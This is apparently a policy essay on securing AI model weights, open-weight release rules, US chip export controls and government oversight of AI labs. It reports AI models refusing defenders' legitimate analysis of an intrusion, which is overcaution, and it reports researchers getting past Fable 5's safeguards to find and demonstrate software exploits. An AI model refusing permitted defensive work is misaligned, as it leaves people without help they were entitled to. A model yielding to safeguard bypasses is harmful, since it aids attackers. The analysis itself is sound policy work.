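OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July is the best evidence that defenders need open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the intrusion, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how the staff then worked out what had happened with help from Nvidia's compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

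This is a serious argument against a ban on existing open models, since a company in the middle of an attack can't wait for a developer to approve its account. It applies less to stronger models. GLM-5.2 was already available to attackers, so using it for defense gave them nothing new. Publishing a better hacking model would help both attackers and defenders, and attackers might use it sooner. Defenders could also use a stronger model without having its weights, through accounts set up before an emergency. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access for defensive work, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

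Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in the same article that once comparable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep the capability from malicious people elsewhere. That is a good reason to let Americans publish models that are no more dangerous than those already online, but not more dangerous ones.

### The August framework and what followed

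In August, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing frontier models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework is voluntary and covers only closed models. According to Xinhua, companies are to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and open-weight models might be reviewed later if they make a breakthrough. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework, which explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release.

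Exempting open-weight models but not closed ones from testing before release works against nonproliferation, because that test is the last chance to stop an open-weight model, while a closed one can still be withdrawn later. The exemption makes more sense for protecting the national lead, because it spares American open developers a delay that their Chinese rivals wouldn't face. Even so, Kyle Chan of Brookings noted that the best open models are mostly Chinese, and concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed American companies than of Chinese competition.

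Since then, most of the activity has concerned what the government itself buys. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers, along with "derivative" models based on their weights or outputs. Neither was law at that point. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think a ban on government use of DeepSeek could also influence private companies.

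In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States still had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". One candidate is Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI published in October. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying against restrictions. Washington was promoting American open models and limiting government use of Chinese ones, but it had no clear rule for when an American model was too dangerous to publish.

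### Testing every model before it reaches the market

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, American or Chinese, open or closed, be required to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. An industry body supervised by the government could run the tests, as one does for stockbrokers, or CAISI could oversee approved auditors. The regulator could withdraw a model if later tests found a new problem. China would have little basis for calling this unfair, since it already screens every public AI model, foreign or domestic, for forbidden content.

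Amodei also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from startups and universities, which partly addresses Sacks's worry about queues. An American developer whose model fails can keep the weights private, but a Chinese developer could still publish a model that failed or was never submitted. The rule would then keep that model from law-abiding American companies and hardly anyone else. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading Beijing to take part.

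A test also needs a standard for passing. If the regulator rejects any open model that could help someone cause serious harm, it may have to reject models weaker than ones already online. It would be better to ask how much harm the new model would add beyond what existing models already make possible.

### A rule on added risk

AI safety advocates and China hawks could both accept a simple rule of publishing only models that add little to what people can already download. To apply it, testers would remove the refusals from the new model and from the best existing open-weight models, give each the same extra training and tools, and compare them separately in each dangerous field.

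The added risk depends on how much more dangerous the new model is and how long it stays ahead. Let h be the monthly chance of a catastrophe with the models already online, h′ the chance once the new model is online too, and T the number of months before someone else publishes an equally dangerous one. For small chances,

added risk ≈ (h′ − h) × T.

Suppose a model is two months ahead of the best open one, so T is 2. If it is only slightly better at everything, h might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, and publication would add 0.2 percentage points of risk. If it is the first downloadable model that can run a whole attack for a novice, h′ might be 2 percent, and the added risk would be 3 points, 15 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show that "two months ahead" isn't precise enough for a decision. The tester also has to ask whether that two-month lead takes the model past a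 danger threshold.

T is a forecast and can be wrong, so a regulator should leave a margin for delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the next comparable Chinese model slipped by six months, T would rise from 2 months to 8, and the added risk of the second model would rise from 3 points to 12.

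If the new model matches the best open one in every dangerous field, h′ equals h and the added risk is close to zero, however long T is. The main exception is a model that is much cheaper to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it needs a lot of hardware. An equally capable model that fitted on a laptop would give many more people access to the same skills.

Publishing a model about as capable as existing open ones also has benefits. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. A carefully trained American model could prevent accidents by replacing a less carefully trained one in thousands of ordinary products. It wouldn't stop criminals, who could keep using the old model.

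### Where the goals still disagree

A hawk has more reason to publish the model that is two months ahead of the best open model, because it would become the best open model in the world and win users from Chinese ones. If the best closed models are four to seven months ahead of the current best open one, American companies would still have closed models two to five months ahead of the one they published. For a safety advocate, the same release leaves two months less to prepare defenses, so software companies that expected five months' notice of a new hacking ability would have three.

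A hawk also counts the models that Chinese developers keep private, as they would when judging what a thief would gain. The table assumes that the testers' results are reliable.

| Model an American company might publish | Nonproliferation goal | National-lead goal |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the best open model in every dangerous field | Publish | Publish, to win users |
| Two months ahead, with no important new danger | Publish after warning defenders | Usually publish |
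| Two months ahead, and the first open model that can run a whole attack for a novice | Keep closed | Divided: it would win users but also help hostile hackers |
| Better than any open model at designing pathogens, but no better than one China has in private | Keep closed | Little objection on grounds of the lead |
| Far ahead at something valuable but harmless, such as designing batteries | Publish | Keep closed |

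In the last row, the safety advocate is more relaxed than the hawk. A rule that considers only danger would let American companies give China commercially valuable models, so a hawk would want a second test for commercial value.

Small advances can also add up. If an American company publishes a model two months ahead of the best open one, that model becomes the new baseline, and a rival can publish another two months ahead of it. After six such releases, open models could be a year more advanced. Chinese developers could also train on each release and catch up sooner. To prevent this, the regulator could compare American models with the best open-weight model from any other country, and count the added risk of all recent American releases together.

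If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, the rule allows Americans to publish one just as dangerous. Some safety advocates will dislike letting the least careful developer in the world set the standard, but refusing to publish the American model wouldn't make the Chinese one unavailable, and the effort would do more good if it went into defenses or an agreement with Beijing. The United States could still lead in open models, because the rule limits only dangerous abilities. American developers could compete on price, reliability, languages and most kinds of useful work.

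### Signs of a poor rule

One sign of misdirected protection is a company spending heavily to guard a model weaker than one its rival gives away. The company may have good business reasons to keep the weights, such as protecting its methods or its sales, but these don't justify spending public money on strong protection. Officials can find such cases by recording when an open-weight model first matched each guarded model in every dangerous field. If that happened many months ago, the protection should move to a newer model.

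The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* criticizes the leading American developers for not publishing even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes giving developers the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, if they publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule once independent evaluators have passed them. A schedule would help customers plan, but fixed dates could put pressure on the evaluators if Chinese releases slowed down. It would be safer to promise publication within, say, three months of another open model reaching the same level.

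Test results for open-weight models would show if a rule is too loose. If the best score for hacking or biology jumps on the day of an American release, and no other open model reaches that score for months, the company published too early. The regulator can't undo the release, but it can correct its forecasts before the next one. It should also investigate any developer that calls a model open to avoid the August framework's tests for closed models.

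A rule based on nationality also fails, because American companies build on Chinese models. Cursor built a coding agent on Kimi, and according to Cotton, defense contractors use Cursor's tools. The model that helped Hugging Face was a Chinese one that Nvidia had compressed. If an agency knows the brand names of its AI tools but not which models they were built on, a ban on Chinese models will mostly lead it to use those models under other brand names.

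## Combining weight security with chip export controls

Many China hawks and safety advocates who want weights secured also want to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Securing weights alone would not stop a state with plenty of chips from building a good model itself. If only chip sales were limited, a state could still steal a model, although it would need chips to run it for many users and to train a successor.

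The effects of weight security and export controls also multiply. Suppose an American model gets twice as much useful work out of each chip as the best Chinese one, and the United States has five times as many chips. Its combined advantage is 10 to 1. That falls to 5 to 1 if China either steals the model or doubles its number of chips, and to 2.5 to 1 if it does both.

Tighter chip controls make model weights more tempting to steal, and so more important to secure. A country that can't get enough chips for training can avoid much of that computation by taking a finished model. In The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney warned that distilling stolen models into smaller ones would let China bypass the controls.

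### The first controls and the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the Commerce Department, introduced the main controls in October 2022. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), they target advanced chips, chipmaking machines and their parts, and design software. Nvidia then made slower chips for China that stayed just under the limits. In October 2023, BIS (2023) tightened the rules, citing China's military modernization. From November 17, sellers also needed a license to supply the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

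The Biden administration announced the much broader diffusion rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get hardly any. Most other countries would each get a quota for 2025 to 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with some exceptions for small orders and approved data centers.

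The rule also covered weights. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), companies would need a license to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training the model had taken at least 10^26 operations. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 50,000 of them would reach that threshold in about two months. Companies based in the United States or an allied country would not need a license if they kept the weights out of embargoed countries and in a facility that met BIS's security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

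That last exemption fits both goals, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one that is freely available. The threshold fits them less clearly. BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for performance, which suits hawks, who care about general ability, but a smaller model trained on biological data could be dangerous far below 10^26 operations. License requirements also don't stop theft. The storage standard was probably the most useful part, because it would have required companies to protect the copies in their foreign data centers.

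The AI Diffusion Rule's licensing requirements never took effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but BIS began to withdraw the rule on May 13. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued guidance the same day on smuggling and on chips for AI training. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including its category for weights, until November 2026. Covino and Delaney had urged the Trump administration to consider a similar security requirement for models kept abroad. In June 2026, the administration applied export law to models in a different way through its order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

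### Selling some chips and blocking others

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips if the US government received a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. BIS, which had normally refused such sales, would now judge each one separately. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chips, that making more for China won't take factory capacity from them, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance, according to the notice in the Federal Register. Better chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, remained restricted.

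In 2026, BIS addressed two gaps in the chip export controls. Some Chinese companies seemed to be getting chips through branches in countries such as Malaysia, and on May 31 BIS reminded sellers that such sales had required licenses since 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported. Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, which a rule that took effect on November 19 restricts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit equals about 760 H100s for each data center or group of linked ones. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception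 for many American buyers.

On November 23, the U.S. government added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

### The smuggling inquiries and the bills in Congress

The largest inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts its history. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its rules, a new Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars, and spent the money on AI chips that needed no license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly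 put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, add that the committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. McGuire mainly complains that nobody has established how many chips reached China. Without that number, officials can't tell how extensively China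 could run a stolen model.

McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the limits on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, including a ban on sending China any immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Lawmakers are also considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act would require some way of showing where exported chips are, such as inspections, company statements or a signal from the chip itself. The semiconductor industry's trade group called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic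 sponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

Kimi K3 is already public, but its size makes it a useful stand-in for a stolen frontier model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation, gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. Nvidia notes that it stores them in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they fill

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

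The weights alone take up at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs memory for each conversation, and it runs more efficiently on many chips working together. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. The H200s that China may now buy have 141 gigabytes each, so ten of them could hold the weights.

One installation of 64 chips can serve many users at once. The table uses round numbers as illustrative assumptions: an installation can run 1,000 AI agents, renting a chip costs $3 an hour, and buying one with its share of a server costs $40,000.

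| Thief | What it wants to run | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | One installation | 64 | About $138,000 a month to rent |
| Intelligence agency | Ten installations, or 10,000 agents | 640 | About $26 million to buy |
| State using AI across its economy | 10,000 installations, or 10 million agents | 640,000 | About $26 billion to buy |

The cost of renting chips hinders the criminal group, and the rental company might notice what the group is running. But a day's rent is only about $4,600, and a patient group could do without AI chips entirely. K3 uses just 104 billion of its parameters, or about 52 gigabytes of data, for each token. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 500 gigabytes a second, could produce nearly ten tokens a second, or a million in a little over a day. That is slow but usable for writing malicious software. Chip controls are therefore no substitute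 for keeping the weights from criminals.

An intelligence agency could easily afford 640 chips. The November rule wouldn't stop it either, because a Chinese company could rent enough chips for 11 installations in a single data center without reaching the limit, and more in data centers not linked to that one. The same limit would seriously hinder training, because 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the rate used above.

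For a state that wants to run millions of agents, chips are the main constraint. It would have to buy, smuggle or make hundreds of thousands of chips, and it couldn't use them to train the stolen model's successor while they were running the stolen model. Smuggling on the scale suspected at Megaspeed would matter to such a state because, at the table's prices, each billion dollars buys 25,000 chips, enough for about 390 installations.

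### Who wants chip controls, and what they would trade

Hawks want to deny China advanced AI chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Senator Cotton takes the same position, which also has Democratic support. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. In talks with Beijing, people who hold this view would probably refuse to discuss chips and offer something else, such as lower tariffs.

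Safety advocates have two further reasons to support the controls. With fewer chips, developers scale up their models more slowly, which leaves more time to make them safe. Chips could also help governments verify an agreement to limit AI, because inspectors can count chips but can't count copies of a file. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI in the United States and China, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

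Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who studied how governments could halt dangerous AI work, are among those who see controls this way. Someone who wants such a halt might offer China more chips in return for inspections and a limit on training, and accept the same limit on American companies. A hawk would see both concessions as giving away America's lead. Dario Amodei is between the two camps, since he wants to keep advanced chips from China but also to have Beijing take part in testing models.

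The difference already affects how people read the bills. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, posted on a forum popular with safety advocates, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections. A smuggler could move chips before a scheduled visit, so Rehman wants surprise inspections like those for nuclear sites. Commerce could also choose another method and require no inspections, and it would have up to a year to impose its choice. Location signals may be enough if the purpose is only to catch smugglers, but an agreement with China would need inspections that both sides trust.

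A third camp would sell chips so that China keeps depending on American technology. Huang has argued for this for years, and Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. This camp argues that sales pay for American research and take customers from Huawei. Trump's H200 decision follows much of the same reasoning. This camp would be the most willing to trade looser controls for access to Chinese markets or minerals.

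The White House has already held back measures against Chinese companies for diplomatic reasons. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reports that the White House put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List before Trump visited Xi Jinping. China could retaliate by restricting the rare-earth minerals that electronics makers need. The administration also seems divided. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it unusually noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which suggests that the push didn't come from Lutnick's department.

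China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and that possibility gives China a good reason not to become dependent. The chips also keep working after a sale, so if China later steals a model, it can run the model on H200s it bought legally. A policymaker who favors sales should therefore want stronger weight security than a hawk would need under a complete ban.

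### Chinese chips and efficient methods

Critics say the controls help Huawei by forcing Chinese companies to buy from it. The controls probably do speed up Chinese chipmaking, though Beijing was already spending heavily on it years before 2022. So far the effect looks small next to American production, since the estimate Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's, a share that is falling. But Anthropic supports the controls, and Huawei's output can grow even while that share falls, because Nvidia's is growing so fast.

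The objection is strongest against a policy that blocks chips but lets China buy the machines to make them, because Chinese factories then have both a protected market and the tools to supply it. The MATCH Act addresses this, so it matters more to the controls' long-term success than another limit on Nvidia's sales.

The controls may also push Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. K3 saves computing power by using four-bit weights and activating under 4 percent of its parameters at a time. American developers use similar techniques with far more chips, so scarcity can't be the only cause. Efficiency hasn't made up for the shortage, if Moonshot is right that losing its overseas computing power would at least double the time between its major models.

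The damage to the national lead is limited because Americans can adopt any method that Chinese developers publish, but the damage to nonproliferation could be greater. If the number of chips needed for a given capability halved every year, a 64-chip installation would shrink to eight chips in three years, and many more criminals could afford it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models this process and concludes that export controls delay proliferation only for a limited time, because better hardware and methods keep lowering the cost of reproducing a capability. It recommends using that time to build defenses and to control the other things needed to turn a model into a weapon. For a pathogen, that could mean screening DNA orders.

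### How a failure would show

The price of restricted chips in China is an early sign of whether export controls are working. If the chips sell there for twice the American price, buyers are having trouble getting them. If the price difference disappears while the rules stay the same, either smugglers are meeting the demand or Chinese chips have become good enough to replace them. Unannounced counts of the chips in foreign data centers would help determine which explanation is right, and would supply the number that McGuire says is missing.

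If a Chinese model is much better than its developer's known chips could have produced, officials should investigate several possible explanations. The developer may have smuggled or secretly rented chips, found a better method, distilled an American model or stolen its weights. If officials look only for smuggling, they may tighten chip controls while a thief keeps copying new models. They should compare chip records with evidence of intrusions before choosing a response.

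Foreign data centers that run American models deserve a separate check, because the weights and the chips are in the same place and one corrupt operator could give a Chinese customer both. Now that the diffusion rule's storage standard is gone, officials could ask for a list of all these sites, showing which closed models each one holds and who last tested its security. A site with a valid chip license but no recent security test is a gap in the policy, even if all its chips are accounted for.

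To support nonproliferation, testers could record each year the cheapest hardware on which any model, open or stolen, can carry out a given dangerous task. Once an ordinary office server can run such a model at a useful speed, controls on chip sales to China will do almost nothing to stop criminals who have the weights.

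## Deciding how much control the government should have over secured labs

A company can't reach SL5 by itself, because the isolated buildings and vetted staff it needs depend on powers that only a government has. A government can check job applicants against its intelligence files, expel foreign agents, and threaten those agents' governments with consequences. Its intelligence agencies also know which foreign services are targeting the company, and much of that information is classified.

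Helping labs secure their models gives the government influence over them. An agency that grants security clearances decides who may work on a model and can remove a researcher by withdrawing a clearance. Agencies that share classified warnings also choose which executives may hear them. Safety advocates and China hawks who want the same protection can therefore disagree sharply about how much control the government should get in return.

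### From advice to a state-run project

| Degree of control | What the government does | What the company still decides | Who has asked for something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and shared intelligence | Warns the company about attackers and helps test its defenses | Everything | Covino and Delaney, Rosen |
| Mandatory standards | Sets minimum security or testing rules and penalizes companies that break them | How to meet the rules, and what to build | Amodei |
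| Evaluators inside labs | Sends its own staff to examine unreleased models | Research and sales, unless the evaluators can block them | Amodei |
| Classified work | Decides who may work on a model and what they may publish | What to do with its unclassified products | Arnold, for the riskiest models |
| State-run project | Directs the research and owns or controls the results | Very little | Aschenbrenner, in a looser form |

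Classification, the biggest step, stops almost everyone outside the government from learning about a model. A safety advocate may fear that but welcome evaluators, who let the government learn more about the model. A hawk may want both classification and evaluators.

### Nuclear secrecy as a precedent

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fissile material is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a physicist working alone at home, and it stays secret until officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that something is secret, and the rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a private company's weights.

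A similar law for AI would make a model secret as soon as it crossed a danger threshold, so a dangerous model would never be legally unprotected. Arnold wants the riskiest models and the methods for building them treated as state secrets, but he thinks a full state effort like the Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

The comparison with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 fails in several ways. The government already owned the bomb project in 1946, whereas today's AI developers are private companies with hundreds of millions of customers. A bomb design has almost no civilian use, while a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software can also write ordinary software. Congress had to loosen the Act in 1954 to allow private nuclear power stations.

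Nuclear secrets also stayed valuable for longer. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years to test its own bomb, while open-weight models match the best closed ones at hacking after four to seven months. Officials also have trouble keeping ideas secret when people can work them out from public sources. In 1979 a court stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information.

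The case for secrecy is in one way stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Someone who learned how to build a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only chips, which are easy to rent. A sensible law would therefore make weights secret from the moment they are created, as nuclear secrecy rules do for weapons information, but it would cover only weights and not published research. The secrecy would end automatically once anyone could download an equally dangerous model.

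### The executive order of June 2

In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on early government access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing.

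An earlier draft allowed a wait of up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. If open-weight models take four months to catch up, a company loses about a quarter of the time it has the better product to sell with a 30-day wait, and about three-quarters with a 90-day wait. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because Chinese developers can't distill a model until they have access to it.

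The order omits much of what each camp cares about most. The NSA's test covers hacking but not biological weapons. The 30 days are counted back from a model's release, so a company could use the model to automate its own research for months before the government saw it. The order also doesn't require developers to protect their weights.

Outsiders can't see where the threshold lies either. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training for it and attackers from learning from it. But the NSA could keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities it tests and how it decides.

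### The order of June 12

Ten days later, on June 12, the government showed that it could also act without a company's agreement. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. To comply with the order, Anthropic had to shut both down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

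In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that it knew of no earlier case in which Washington had used export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department relied on export law from 2018, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

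Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and those models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the order took a product away from customers to block something anyone could already do. The government may have had other reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an alleged link to China whose role remained unclear.

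On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's license requirement. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick reports of misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

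According to The Next Web, Anthropic apparently had to meet the government's conditions for lifting the controls before it could get back online. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). No published standard defines that word, so it could mean anything from stopping hackers to pleasing the administration. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

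The order came three days after the models' release, which shows how quickly the executive branch can act. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law. In June, the company had no published standard to meet or written reasons to respond to.

### The request to pause cryptography research

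Later in the year, the government also tried to limit research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government their progress was much faster than expected. They thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

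The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. But two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, with Google's work at a near standstill since November and Anthropic's on hold since October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

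OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They won't publish their methods. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

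The NSA is considering further rules, according to Reuters' sources. These might require people in the AI industry to have government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and make companies limit what their customers can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

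The case for government involvement is much stronger here than it was in June. A published attack could expose bank transfers and medical records before anyone had replaced the old encryption, and the NSA has experts who can judge the danger. The agency also warned the public on December 2 and told organizations how to move to newer methods. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if it saw a weakness first, it could exploit it before anyone fixed it. A better rule would require each finding to go to an agency responsible for defense at the same time, and set a date for warning those affected.

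Secrecy can also fail when other people can find the same mathematics. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, academic papers and free software spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had lifted most of the controls by 2000.

The cryptography request seems to be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls this "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's caution. The practice is hard to reconcile with an executive order that describes its process as voluntary. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)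 reports that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. These groups can't comment usefully on the government's decisions about unreleased models if it keeps those decisions secret from them.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei wants the government's role written into law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the frontier labs and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

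The wait could matter a great deal to a hawk. Suppose a company builds two such models a year, and its research runs at half speed during each wait because staff have to keep using the older model. It would lose two to three months of progress a year. If Chinese developers kept up the old American pace and didn't wait, a six-month American lead would disappear in two to three years. A hawk might still accept the delay if the company used it to move the new model into a more secure building, which would protect the weights when they were most valuable to China.

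David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The risk is real, because a rich company can pay for tests and paperwork more easily than a new one. But the exemption Amodei has proposed for weaker models would spare most small developers, and the government could pay for the evaluators.

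RUSI worries that the government could also capture the companies. Officials can influence what a company builds when it negotiates alone with a government that can punish it. A company that gives in may gain an advantage over its rivals, because the government is also a large customer. A public rule that applied equally to every frontier developer would make both kinds of capture easier to see.

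### Where supporters of weight security disagree

Hawks who want secrecy and state direction argue that a spy can learn from a published risk report which model to steal and which defenses are weak. Each outside tester is one more person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A state-run project could put scarce security experts, guards and chips in one place, and wouldn't have to rush a model's release to satisfy customers.

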